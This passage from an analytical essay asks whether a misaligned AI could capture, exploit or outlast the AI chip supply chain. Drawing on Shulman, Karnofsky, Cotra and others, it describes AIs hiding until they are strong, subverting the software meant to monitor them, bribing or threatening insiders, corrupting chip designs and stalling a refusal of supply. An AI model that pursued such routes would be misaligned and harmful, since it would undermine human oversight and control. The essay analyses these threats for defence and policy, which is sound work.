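Continued supply requires the least from a supplier, because people only have to go on as before. Corrupting chips requires a change that some engineers might notice, but one flaw could affect many AI accelerators, since a single company designs most of them. Exclusive supply would be the hardest to hide, because customers who lost their allocation would complain and competition authorities would probably investigate.

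Supplying only one side could also get the factories destroyed. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board", which it could do with missiles, without an invasion. The argument is about rivalry between states, but an AI that steered TSMC's output towards one side would create much the same incentive. An AI that depended on those factories would therefore have reason to keep them supplying everyone.

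### Whether the AI needs new chips

An AI that wants to expand will eventually want more chips. Cotra points out that AIs could first make room for more copies by running themselves more efficiently, but she expects these improvements to run out at some point. Chips also fail, so even an AI that didn't want more copies would eventually need replacements.

It is less clear how soon the AI would need them. Shulman told Patel that better software makes every existing chip more useful, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. He therefore expects an AI to favour software early in a takeover. Some people go further and think the chips already running would be enough. This is the third case, discussed next.

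However, the capture argument can still hold if an AI might need the chips but isn't certain to, because keeping the supply going would be worthwhile if it took very little effort.

### Supply through ordinary business

While nobody knows that an AI is misaligned, suppliers will serve it by filling orders. Its developer buys chips because customers want more of the AI, TSMC makes the chips, and ASML's engineers maintain the machines, all for ordinary reasons. The AI only has to prevent a decision to refuse supply, and doesn't otherwise need to influence any of them.

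This is probably the strongest point in the capture argument, and Shulman comes closest to stating it. In his scenario, the AIs first take over the servers they run on, including the software meant to monitor them. People keep providing computing power, supervising the AIs and building robots with their help, and everything appears to be going well. Shulman thinks the AIs would have good reason to stay hidden. An AI that revealed itself too early would be easy to attack, because there are a limited number of giant data centres and people know where they are. If it waits, people build more chip factories, computers and robots for it. In the end, he says, the takeover might consist of a largely automated military disobeying an order.

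Karnofsky also expects humans to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. The AIs in his scenario mostly behave well until they have a real chance of winning, which he compares to a population avoiding isolated, doomed attacks before a revolution. Some AIs would still cause trouble, but he doubts that these scattered incidents would make the whole world stop using AI.

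Shulman and Karnofsky both ask what would follow if AIs wanted to take over and could coordinate with each other. They give reasons why such AIs would hide, but much weaker reasons to think they could hide for years. Shulman himself says that some AIs might act early because they expected newer models to replace them, or because people might discover them while they waited.

A misaligned AI could gain a lot by waiting. If the alarm came after a few years of rapid growth, most of the chips running that day would date from before anyone had a reason to refuse to supply them. Some would belong to operators with no connection to the AI, but a widely used AI could be running on many of the rest.

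Preventing a refusal also looks easier than winning somebody's active help, because a refusal has to get through several stages. Somebody has to find evidence. Their superiors have to believe it. A board or government has to accept the cost of acting on it, and staff have to carry out the order. Then the decision has to survive the protests of customers and allies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of these five stages has an 80 percent chance of going well. The chance that the refusal happens and lasts is then

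$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

An AI could cut the total to about 16 percent by reducing just one of the five probabilities to 40 percent. It could target the weakest stage, for instance by making the evidence look ambiguous. The real probabilities are unknown, and they would be much higher after a disaster visible to everybody. Several governments could also each refuse separately, which helps the human side.

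Barnett describes how the losses from refusing could grow even if no AI tried to increase them. As businesses, armies and private life come to rely on AI, holding it back causes greater immediate losses. Investors also commit money on the assumption that progress will continue. Barnett discusses limits on AI development in general, and would ideally let people keep using existing systems to reduce the losses from such limits. A refusal to supply chips would also leave existing systems running, which makes it easier to accept than a shutdown but less effective.

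The point about ordinary business has a weakness as an argument about concentration, however, because an AI that nobody suspects would receive chips from fifty suppliers as easily as from two. Having few suppliers matters only once somebody considers refusing, or once the AI wants something unusual, such as a corrupted design. The AI then has fewer people to influence, but people who want to refuse also have fewer firms to coordinate.

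### Whether people would work for an AI they knew about

Once people discovered the AI, it would need some of them to knowingly keep making chips for it, at least until machines could do the work. Cotra calls a population of AI systems "self-sufficient" if it, along with its factories, mines, power plants and robots, could keep maintaining and multiplying itself after every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. But she does not think AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they took power. In Planned Obsolescence she calls it plausible that AIs could "maintain robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks". They might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing some people into building what they needed.

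In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated what such control would look like. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10 percent, and his median estimate was 50 years. Cotra asked him about an easier milestone, in which AIs need only a thousand people doing unskilled physical work. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions, so the AI would not need specialists from chip factories.

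Lee agreed that something like this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can do. An AI could make all the high-level decisions for a society and direct its workers step by step, if the workers were willing. But he didn't think people would put up with it, and hoped they wouldn't, though he gave no detailed argument.

Lee's estimate of the numbers makes his doubt more convincing. He thought such a society would need tens of millions of people, because many jobs in widely scattered places include a small part that machines can't do. A mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile, and somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under houses to connect cables. Cotra replied that she pictured millions of robots, with only thousands of people doing the remaining tasks. Lee still thought this was far too few. Tens of millions of people in many countries would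 be much harder to watch and control than a thousand, and any of them might slow down, strike or sabotage the work.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the AI population. She wants someone to work out the number properly and track it as it falls, because once it reaches thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough to sustain the AIs. Capture gets easier as the number falls, since each worker a machine replaces is one fewer person who can refuse.

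Lee's objection applies mainly to an AI that rules openly. People already take instructions from software in paid warehouse and delivery jobs. Rodriguez, summarising Kokotajlo's views for 80,000 Hours, describes superintelligences coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones, as a possible step towards a robot economy. She expects enormous pressure to try this, because whoever did it first would gain economic and military advantages. If it began as a well-paid job with a human-owned company, the workers would have little reason to object, and they might not learn until much later, if ever, that an AI was in charge.

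### The knowledge in the chip factories

An AI may be able to direct construction workers through an earpiece, but it could coach chipmakers only if it already knew how to make chips. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He reasoned that thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

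*The Silicon Leash*, by the pseudonymous blogger dnhkng, argues that an AI that seized the chip factories by force would lose the hands-on knowledge needed to run them well, and so would need willing human cooperation for at least a decade. TSMC and Samsung use the same ASML machines and have comparable research budgets, yet by the blog's figures more than 90 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre chips worked in 2025, compared with about half of Samsung's. Even with everyone cooperating, the engineers for TSMC's Arizona plant needed 12 to 18 months of hands-on training in Taiwan.

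The figures are estimates, and the gap doesn't measure know-how alone, because the two firms use different transistor designs at 3 nanometres. But the general point seems right, and it is a good reason to doubt that an AI could take over a chip factory by force. It is a much weaker reason to doubt capture, because a captured TSMC would still have its engineers, and the AI would have strong reasons to keep them, pay them well and avoid frightening them.

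Cotra gave two replies on tacit knowledge: companies will train AI systems on what the Taiwanese engineers do, because automating it would be profitable, and AIs may become generally capable enough to work things out from textbooks and trial and error. Both would shorten how long an AI needed the engineers' cooperation and bring AI further into the factories before anyone had reason to worry about it.

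Replacing the workers quickly might gain an AI little in any case. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* estimates that if capable humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, output of advanced chips would grow by about 17 to 18 percent a year over the next two to three years instead of 14 percent. If those rates lasted, output would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The author, who spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip factories, is fairly confident about where the current bottlenecks are but much less confident about what advanced AI could do, and a far more capable AI might redesign the process altogether. Still, the estimate suggests that for the next few years, an AI would get most of the chips it could hope for by keeping the existing staff working.

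This also affects how long capture would have to last. If Cotra is right, an AI might need the suppliers for less than a decade, but if Lee is right, it might need them for half a century, through many changes of management and government. In Lee's case, the suppliers would be more valuable to an AI but much harder to keep under its control.

### How few people decide

A few boards and governments could stop production of the newest chips. Perhaps a few dozen organisations could seriously interrupt the supply of AI chips, counting ASML, TSMC and the firms that supply memory, optics and materials.

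But these organisations contain many people who can say no. A chief executive who ordered something strange would face a board, lawyers, auditors and large shareholders. TSMC also has tens of thousands of employees, and a ministry faces opposition politicians, courts and journalists. So it is probably easier to get a few leaders to do nothing than to get them to act. A leader may have to explain much less when postponing a refusal than when changing the customer list.

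An AI that wanted supply to continue could also repeat arguments that honest people already make. Stratechery favours selling Nvidia chips to China and letting Chinese companies order from TSMC, so that China depends on TSMC and has a reason not to destroy it. The same article supports banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories. This position may be correct, but officials would hear reasonable arguments for continuing to ship chips with or without an AI's involvement, so an AI's influence over supply decisions would be hard to spot.

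### Routes of influence

The easiest way to gain influence over a supplier is to be a large customer. A big buyer can pay early, reserve capacity years ahead or help finance a factory, and a supplier that has expanded for one customer will hesitate to lose it. The chipmakers that invested in ASML gained a stake in its success in roughly this way. An AI inside a leading developer would not need its own money, because the developer would be buying chips anyway.

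An AI without a developer's backing would have to earn or steal money, and would achieve less that way. Shulman points out that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a nation-scale military. It would not buy control of TSMC either, but it could pay people to do things. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes human allies renting servers and acquiring property for an AI. The authorities might find this hard to detect because the property would officially belong to people.

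A misaligned AI could also gain control by persuading managers and officials. Patel cited Lyndon Johnson to show what one skilled person can do. Johnson convinced southern segregationists for decades that he was on their side, took their help, and then pushed through civil rights laws as president. Shulman cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which most of the fighters were local people who had their own grievances against the Aztecs. The Spanish later subjugated these allies too. Shulman thinks human factions could similarly do much of the work of an AI takeover while pursuing their own interests.

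Shulman imagines an AI offering technology to countries that have fallen behind, such as North Korea, in return for workers and data centres. The countries with sole suppliers mostly belong to the leading group or are close allies of it, so they have less to gain from such a bargain and more to lose. They may still fear that a rival will overtake them if they slow down, and an AI could exploit this fear without offering anything. Patel doubted that even China or Russia would be foolish enough to trade with a rogue AI, but noted that it could pretend to be a human group. Shulman says people resist persuasion, and he treats propaganda as only one of several tools an AI would have.

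An AI could also recruit insiders through payment, promises or threats. One promise Karnofsky describes is that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers well. One engineer in the right place might help to corrupt a design or pass on plans, but could do little to make a whole company keep shipping after its government had told it to stop.

The last route is through the AI tools that suppliers use. Cotra expects chipmakers and equipment makers to automate their work as fast as they can, and guesses that chip designers are already using AI-assisted tools wherever possible. If a misaligned AI were one of those tools, it would be inside the firm without having to win anyone over. It might help design the chips and write the summaries that managers read when deciding whether to keep a customer.

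Shulman regards this as especially dangerous for the systems meant to control AIs, which he says would be "vulnerable from the bottom up" if misaligned AIs had helped to design them. Patel compared this to Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson did not claim to have given himself access to every Unix machine, as Patel said, but his 1984 lecture showed that the tools programmers use can add a hidden way into a program, even if nobody can find it by reading the program. The same principle applies to chips, because people cannot check billions of transistors by eye and have to trust the software that does.

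### Whether a few successes would be enough

How many times an AI must succeed depends on its goal. To corrupt most new accelerators, it might only have to affect Nvidia's design process, but it would have to do this again for each new generation or stay involved in the process. To get exclusive supply of the newest chips, it might need only TSMC, but this would attract attention. To keep its supply, it would have to stop every firm and government that could refuse from doing so, and the objection that an AI must control every step of production fully applies here.

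An AI's successes also might not last. A government can lose an election, a company can replace its chief executive, and an investigator can find and expose a corrupted design. A state that bribes or threatens officials in another country has to keep doing it, and an AI probably would too. It could work on many people at once without tiring, but each additional person it approached openly might report it.

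Having few suppliers also helps defenders, because the staff and computers of a dozen firms are easier to protect than those of a thousand. A government that took the threat seriously could vet employees at ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, test finished chips independently and keep AI tools away from the most sensitive design work. These measures would cost much less than a refusal to supply chips. But most security at these firms was presumably built to stop competitors and foreign spies from stealing designs, not to stop an AI from influencing decisions, and nobody will add that protection unless they think the threat is real.

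Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep the number of suppliers small, and would allow the equipment only into places likely to accept future inspections. This is sensible advice against untracked chips, Barnett's main worry, but it would also leave fewer targets for an AI trying to capture suppliers. A safer policy would also protect the remaining firms and ensure that a refusal does not depend on one government or one person who could be persuaded to delay it.

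## The case that new chips matter too little or too late

The arguments for human control and for capture both depend on a misaligned AI needing new chips fairly soon. Some people think it could manage for years or even decades with the AI chips already installed. If they are right, it would matter little who controlled ASML or TSMC.

### Whether an AI could outlive its suppliers

The most extreme cut-off would be the death of everyone who makes, powers or repairs chips. In 2024 Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher, argued online that killing all humans would be suicide for a misaligned AI, because the electricity would fail soon afterwards. The AI would first need a way to maintain and expand its infrastructure, using people, robots or something more exotic such as nanomachines. Jurkovic expected a takeover only after hundreds of thousands of human-level robots were working in factories,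 unless the AI had built nanomachines by then. He suggested that limiting the number and abilities of robots would make a takeover harder.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that the power would last much longer than Jurkovic assumed. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run unattended for weeks or months with no people left to use their electricity. Solar panels and the nuclear batteries that power some spacecraft would also keep working. AIs could prepare by storing energy, learning to run parts of the grid through internet-connected devices, or moving into a data centre with its own power plant. They would need only one working site to start from. Gwern thought AIs could take this course, but did not think they would if they had a better option.

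Some of this overstates the available power. Solar panels lose output over the decades, and a spacecraft's nuclear battery produces a few hundred watts at most, less than a single H100 draws at full load. But a large solar farm could run many chips during the day, which is enough for Gwern's argument.

Jurkovic accepted that the power might last for months. But he thought that if he were an AI with ten thousand robots and his choice of computers, he would struggle to survive for more than a few years and to eventually build new GPUs, the processors Nvidia sells for AI. Gwern answered that "eventually" could mean centuries, because the AIs would inherit every chip on Earth. He believed that chips have a working half-life of several decades, especially when unused, and that there would be millions of new ones in warehouses and in transit alone.

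Another participant objected that the AIs would need far more than a few robots. Something would have to run the chip factories and their suppliers of ultra-pure water and silicon, or build AI hardware in some other way. This objection must eventually hold, since a stock of chips that nobody replaces will run out, but its practical importance depends on how long that would take.

### How fast chips fail

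Suppose that a constant share $\lambda$ of the installed stock fails for good each year and nobody replaces it. If the stock starts at $S_0$, then after $t$ years

$$S(t) = S_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

and it halves every $\ln 2 / \lambda$ years. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it halves in 6.9 years, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ in 2.3 years.

Most public argument about how long AI chips last is about money. Critics of the AI boom say two or three years, which would mean companies are understating their costs, while Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. The lowest figures have a weak basis. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the claim of "three years at most" to an unnamed Google architect quoted by an anonymous investor, probably from a paid interview. As counterevidence, he cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February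 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia began selling in 2020. This is only an executive's word, and it doesn't show how many individual GPUs Amazon replaced in those servers.

Owners also scrap chips that still work. Goedecke's example is a newer chip that does five times the work of an A100 for twice the power, so a company short of electricity might throw out its A100s. If suppliers refused to sell, owners would have no newer chips to switch to and would keep the old ones until they broke, so $\lambda$ should include only physical failure.

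The best long record of GPU failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting hardware failures, counts the first failures among 19,319 of Titan's GPUs. In 3,093 cases the memory had an error that the GPU could not correct, and in 1,127 the GPU lost contact with the rest of the computer. Together these are about 22 percent of the GPUs. Both types often led to replacement, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). If every GPU had run for the full seven years, $\lambda$ would be about 0.035. Replacement GPUs ran for less time, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher.

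Cooling made a large difference to how long Titan's GPUs lasted. Cold air entered the cabinets from below, and Goedecke reports that more than 90 percent of the GPUs in the coolest positions survived six years, compared with a little over 60 percent in the worst positions of the same bottom section. These survival rates correspond to a $\lambda$ of at most 0.018 and 0.085, respectively. An AI that could not replace its chips would have good reason to run them cool.

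Newer chips may be less reliable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, cites a study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on H100s as on A100s, possibly because H100s have more than twice the memory. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, and GPUs or their memory caused about half of them, according to *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures* (Tom's Hardware). At that rate, GPU and memory failures over a year would equal nearly 9 percent of the number of GPUs, which is probably the source of the 9 percent annual failure rate that SpaceDaily attributes to Meta.

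But Meta was counting interruptions to training, and a GPU that interrupts training may work again after a restart. *Leto* reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. Those shares cover failures of every kind. If they held for GPU failures too, Meta would have permanently lost between about 2 and 7 percent of its GPUs a year. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned web page useful mainly for its reasoning, estimates 4 percent by assuming that about half of the GPU-related interruptions required a new part. It also explains that many memory errors do no lasting harm because the H100 can replace a damaged row of memory with a spare one. By the page's figures, this resolves 92 percent of uncorrectable errors.

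A larger and more recent training job gives a similar result. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on about 32,000 GPUs, with about 32 percent of them caused by faults in the GPU or its memory. With eight GPUs to a server, the usual number, that is about 3 percent of GPUs a year. $\lambda$ could be lower than this, because some of these GPUs would have recovered after a restart. It could also be higher, because the engineers had already isolated GPUs that misbehaved, and $\lambda$ should include any that never went back into service.

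IBM reported much higher hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), which would put $\lambda$ between about 0.24 and 0.6. Much of the failed hardware went back to the vendor for repair, so it was not permanently lost as long as the vendor was willing to help.

A $\lambda$ of 0.03 to 0.06 therefore seems realistic for as long as somebody maintains the data centres, and 0.1 is a pessimistic value.

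| Share failing each year ($\lambda$) | Years to halve | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 | 90% | 82% | Titan's best-cooled GPUs |
| 0.04 | 17 | 82% | 67% | Titan as a whole; recent training jobs, after allowing for restarts |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 61% | 37% | Slightly above the GPU interruptions in Meta's training run |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 22% | 5% | Near the low end of IBM's rates, if nobody repaired anything |

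The later years are the least certain, because the formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, and nobody has run modern AI chips for 20 years. Failures can also come in waves. Titan's two main types of failure were both typical signs of a faulty resistor on the circuit board. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, chips shipped in the last two years make up a large majority of the world's AI computing power. Most of the stock is therefore young and consists of a few designs, so one bad component in a popular design could disable much of it within a few years.

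Repair could matter as much as the chips. If 4 percent of GPUs fail in a year, about 28 percent of eight-GPU servers will have at least one dead GPU, since $1 - 0.96^8 \approx 0.28$. Technicians can move working GPUs from one broken server to another, which keeps the loss close to 4 percent. Without technicians, any job that needed complete servers would lose more than a quarter of its machines in the first year. Pumps, fans and power supplies break too. Lee wrote in an earlier Understanding AI article that few if any robots had the dexterity to replace failing servers. If that is still mostly true, a work stoppage by data centre technicians would weaken a misaligned AI much sooner than a halt at ASML would.

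### What a refusal of supply would change

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The equivalent of about 16 million was running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The total tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026.

If every supplier stopped tomorrow, growth would end within months. Wafers already in the factories would take three months or more to become finished chips, and data centres would need up to another quarter to install them. At 2025's rate of growth, the running stock would still increase by about 70 percent in those six months, unless somebody intercepted the deliveries. After that it would shrink. At $\lambda = 0.04$, chip failures would take 27 years to undo one year of tripling, and even at $\lambda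 = 0.1$ they would take 11. If governments want to limit the computing power available to a misaligned AI, refusing supply a year earlier would achieve more than decades of waiting for chips to fail. Software gains could also offset the failures, as some participants in the 2024 exchange expected, because doubling efficiency makes up for halving the stock.

New chips matter much more if the AI has to keep up with rivals. Suppose suppliers refused to sell to only one operator, which ran a misaligned AI on 10 percent of the world's chips, while everyone else's stock kept tripling each year. The operator's share would fall to about 4 percent after one year and 1 percent after two, even though nearly all its chips still worked. Other developers, and governments running AI systems to contain the misaligned one, would pull ahead quickly. Refusing to sell to anyone would not give them this advantage,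 because shares would stay roughly the same.

An AI that didn't have to compete could do a lot with the chips it already had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that a developer with 1 million could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. So a misaligned AI that controlled one large developer's computers could keep training successors after chip deliveries stopped. The five developers in that estimate (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used about 6 million, less than 40 percent of the world's running chips, so the AI could also try to reach many others.

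Most of these chips belong to a few large buyers rather than to the chipmakers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Epoch's list of AI data centres covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world total. Cutting the power at those sites would do more to stop an AI that was already running than closing a chip factory. For the same reason, an AI that needed no new chips would gain more from influence over the big cloud companies than over ASML. The remaining chips are more scattered, and nobody could shut them all down quickly.

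### Whether AIs could rebuild the supply chain

Even if its chips decay slowly, an AI would have to make new ones without human help to last indefinitely. In a later online exchange, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, debated how hard this would be with a commenter who thought that AI depends heavily on modern logistics. The commenter expected robots and power supplies to break down within weeks or months if the industrial economy collapsed, and thought that AIs would then need at least 300 to 3,000 years to rebuild. He also argued that an AI that disrupted civilisation enough to disempower people would destroy the trade it needed to grow.

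Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine that everyone died at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. Each chip and panel the robots scavenged would allow another copy of the AI, and each robot they built from spare parts would speed up the search. Solar cells can last 30 years. Robots that students had built for about $20,000 could already cook a meal under remote control, so he saw no reason such robots could not repair each other. He admitted that running a semiconductor supply chain would take the AIs a long time, but thought they would have enough time.

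The commenter answered that the power grid would fail within days. Byrnes pointed out that his example included solar panels so that it would not need the grid, and the commenter conceded that such an AI could rebuild, "painfully and slowly". The commenter's point about timing was still reasonable. If AIs cannot replace industry quickly, an AI that escapes onto scattered computers is much weaker than one that still has working factories, and people have longer to respond.

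Byrnes also doubted that AIs would need ASML's technology. Electron-beam lithography draws a chip's pattern directly onto the wafer with a beam of electrons. It can print finer detail than EUV, and Byrnes considers the machines far easier to build, but they are extremely slow. He argues that human companies would never pay for square-kilometre warehouses holding millions of these machines, but that AIs with no competitors and plenty of time might. If he is right, ASML's monopoly constrains anyone who needs cheap chips soon, but not an AI that can wait and has a large robot workforce. He did not estimate the power, materials or robots that such warehouses would need, and lithography is only one of many steps in making a chip.

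Cotra thinks AI will probably be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty. By the decay formula, an AI that lost its suppliers today would still have roughly 67 percent of its chips after ten years and 14 percent after fifty if $\lambda = 0.04$. If $\lambda = 0.1$, it would have roughly 37 percent after ten years and less than 1 percent after fifty. These figures overstate how many chips the AI would have left when it became self-sufficient, because both forecasts assume an economy that keeps developing robots and chips, and a cut-off would slow that work.

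Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not very useful. Cotra thinks their main weakness is their "brains", which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind, especially the hands, because picking something up without crushing it takes delicate touch and exactly the right force. He compares the problem to building an artificial bird: aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch.

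If production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled every year, it would pass 100 million a year after about 13 years. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots, so the two roughly agree on how fast production could grow. They disagree about whether today's robots are good enough for those 10 to 20 years to have started.

Lee also worries about repair. A robot with an elbow motor that wears out in a week is not economical, and a large population of such robots would spend much of their time repairing one another. Six years before the conversation, Starship's small wheeled lunch-delivery robots seemed to him ready to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still uncommon, and he suspects that repair and maintenance costs are part of the reason. Waymo's self-driving software likewise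 handled about 99 percent of cases ten years ago, and the rest took much longer than people expected. Cotra accepts that physical limits may matter, and wants to see measurements of how fast robotic hands are improving. But an AI that couldn't buy new chips might accept costs that no company would, so Lee's commercial examples are weaker evidence about what such an AI could do.

He expects factories to keep using specialised machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job, with a person to carry parts and fix breakdowns. If robotics advances rapidly but few companies buy humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people remain essential. Rapid growth in cheap, reliable humanoids would change his mind, even if their hands were still clumsy.

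Lee and Cotra also disagree about the unwritten knowledge in chip factories. Lee's claim that restarting the factories without their staff might take decades assumes that AI systems haven't already learned this knowledge, and he doubts that chipmakers have much reason to teach it to them. He says most routine work is probably automated already, and replacing the remaining staff would save wages without making the machines run much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make and a shortage of trained people holds back expansion. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but wonders whether the hard part is the experts' knowledge rather than the physical work. If it is, demand for chips gives companies a strong reason to teach AI that knowledge, which favours Cotra, though it may also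 be the hardest thing to teach.

Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that companies have an obvious incentive to automate TSMC but a weaker one to automate every mine, chemical plant and parts maker that supplies it. A self-sufficient AI would need all of these suppliers or some substitute, so the slowest to automate could hold up everything else. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from broad training. This is plausible, but it makes her forecast depend on robots that can do nearly anything, not just on excellent robots for chip factories.

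Cotra thinks another route is possible, in which very capable AI systems direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines might make conventional chip factories unnecessary. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find some alternative eventually, but that it could take decades. Neither has much evidence for when this would happen.

Ability alone would not make an AI self-sufficient, because somebody would have to put it to work throughout the supply chain. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives the example of people who still build and maintain power plants themselves. If everyone died, AIs capable of that work might not have enough robots in place to do it. She expects commercial pressure to remove most such gaps within a couple of years of the technology being ready. Lee pointed out in the comments on his earlier article that building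 in secret would be hard while people are still around, because a large factory needs permits, local officials want to know what it is for, and workers talk. He was writing about an AI building weapons, but a chip factory would be at least as hard to hide. An AI seeking independence would therefore have to do much of the work openly, as part of ordinary automation that companies were paying for.

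## How the number of suppliers changes the odds

Until AI systems can make chips without people, a misaligned AI that wants new ones has to get them from suppliers who could refuse. A small model helps show when having few suppliers favours the people refusing and when it favours the AI. Every probability in it is invented, so the results are not forecasts and are useful mainly for finding out which assumptions the answer depends on.

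### Getting chips after an order to refuse

Suppose that making an AI chip takes $n$ steps, that $k$ interchangeable firms can do each step, and that governments have ordered all of them to stop supplying the AI. Each firm supplies it anyway with probability $p$, perhaps because the AI has captured the firm or because nobody there knows who the real customer is. All $k$ firms at a step refuse with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the AI finds at least one willing firm there with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. It needs a willing firm at every step. If the firms decide independently, its chance of getting chips is

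$$P = \left[1-(1-p)^k\right]^n$$

With five steps and $p = 0.3$, the AI's chance of continued supply is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24 percent, if each step has one firm. The chance rises to 3.5 percent with two firms per step and to 12 percent with three, about fifty times the chance with one. For continued supply, then, having few suppliers favours humans, because the AI has no alternative if any sole supplier refuses.

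The comparison assumes that a sole supplier is no more likely to give in than any one of three competitors. People who worry about capture would dispute this, since a sole supplier is a more valuable target. But if three firms each have $p = 0.3$, the AI has a 66 percent chance of finding a willing one, so concentration would favour the AI only if a sole supplier's $p$ were above about 0.66.

The real supply chain has one firm at some steps and several at others. Suppose one firm services the EUV machines, one makes the chips, two can package them, and three each can design them and make the memory. The AI's chance is then

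$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.51 \times 0.657 \times 0.657 \approx 0.02$$

or 2 percent. However many firms joined the other steps, the chance could not exceed 30 percent while ASML remained the only firm able to service its machines. A refusal by ASML would take longer to have an effect than one by TSMC, however, because factories could keep running for a while on the parts they had.

The model probably overstates how much a second or third firm would help the AI. Moving a chip to another foundry takes a year or more, so most steps would behave as if $k$ were 1 in the first months of a refusal. The other firms may also be small. Samsung's foundry revenue is about a twelfth of TSMC's, so an AI with only Samsung on its side would get far fewer chips.

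Repeated attempts improve the AI's odds. If it could make an independent attempt every year for ten years, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 2.4 percent with one firm per step and 73 percent with three. Real attempts would not be independent, since a firm that refused last year would probably refuse again, but the gap between the two structures still widens the longer firms have to keep refusing.

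### Whether anyone orders a refusal

All of this starts from an order to refuse, and there may never be one. Let $r$ be the probability that people order a refusal at all. If they don't, the AI gets its chips through ordinary business. Its overall chance is therefore

$$1 - r(1-P)$$

| Chance that people order a refusal ($r$) | AI gets chips, one firm per step | AI gets chips, three firms per step |
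|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 21% |
| 100% | 0.24% | 12% |

At $r = 0.5$, going from three firms per step to one lowers the AI's chance by only six percentage points, while raising $r$ from 0.5 to 0.6 with one firm per step lowers it by about ten. So unless a refusal is already very likely, the decision to refuse matters far more than industry structure. At $r = 0.9$, structure matters more, since having three firms per step instead of one doubles the AI's chance.

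The number of suppliers could also affect $r$, since having few of them makes a refusal easier to organise but also easier for an AI to prevent. An order to stop deliveries from the only maker of the newest chips would affect every customer, so it would meet more resistance. Having one firm per step stops being an advantage if it lowers $r$ by about 12 percent, for example from 0.50 to 0.44. Nobody seems to have estimated either effect, and a difference that small would be very hard to measure. The claim that concentration strengthens human control therefore depends on a political judgement about $r$ at least as much as on the shape of the supply chain.

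### Corrupted chips and exclusive supply

For corrupted chips, adding suppliers mostly lowers the risk instead. Let $p$ now be the chance that the AI corrupts a given firm's output, and suppose people need at least one clean source, for instance to build the computers that monitor the AI. With one firm at a step, the chance that no clean source is left is 30 percent. With three firms, the AI has to corrupt all of them, and the chance falls to $0.3^3$, or 2.7 percent. A 30 percent chance of secretly corrupting a chipmaker's output may well be too high, but a lower number makes the contrast sharper. At 5 percent, the chance that no clean source is left is one in 20 with a sole supplier and one in 8,000 with three firms.

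Having more firms also makes it more likely that the AI corrupts at least one of them. With three firms, the probability is 66 percent. If the firms are the same size, the average share of corrupted chips is 30 percent whether there is one firm or three, but the damage is spread differently. An AI that needs just a few chips to ignore a stop order would do better with many firms to try, while one that needs a whole monitoring system to fail would do better with a single firm.

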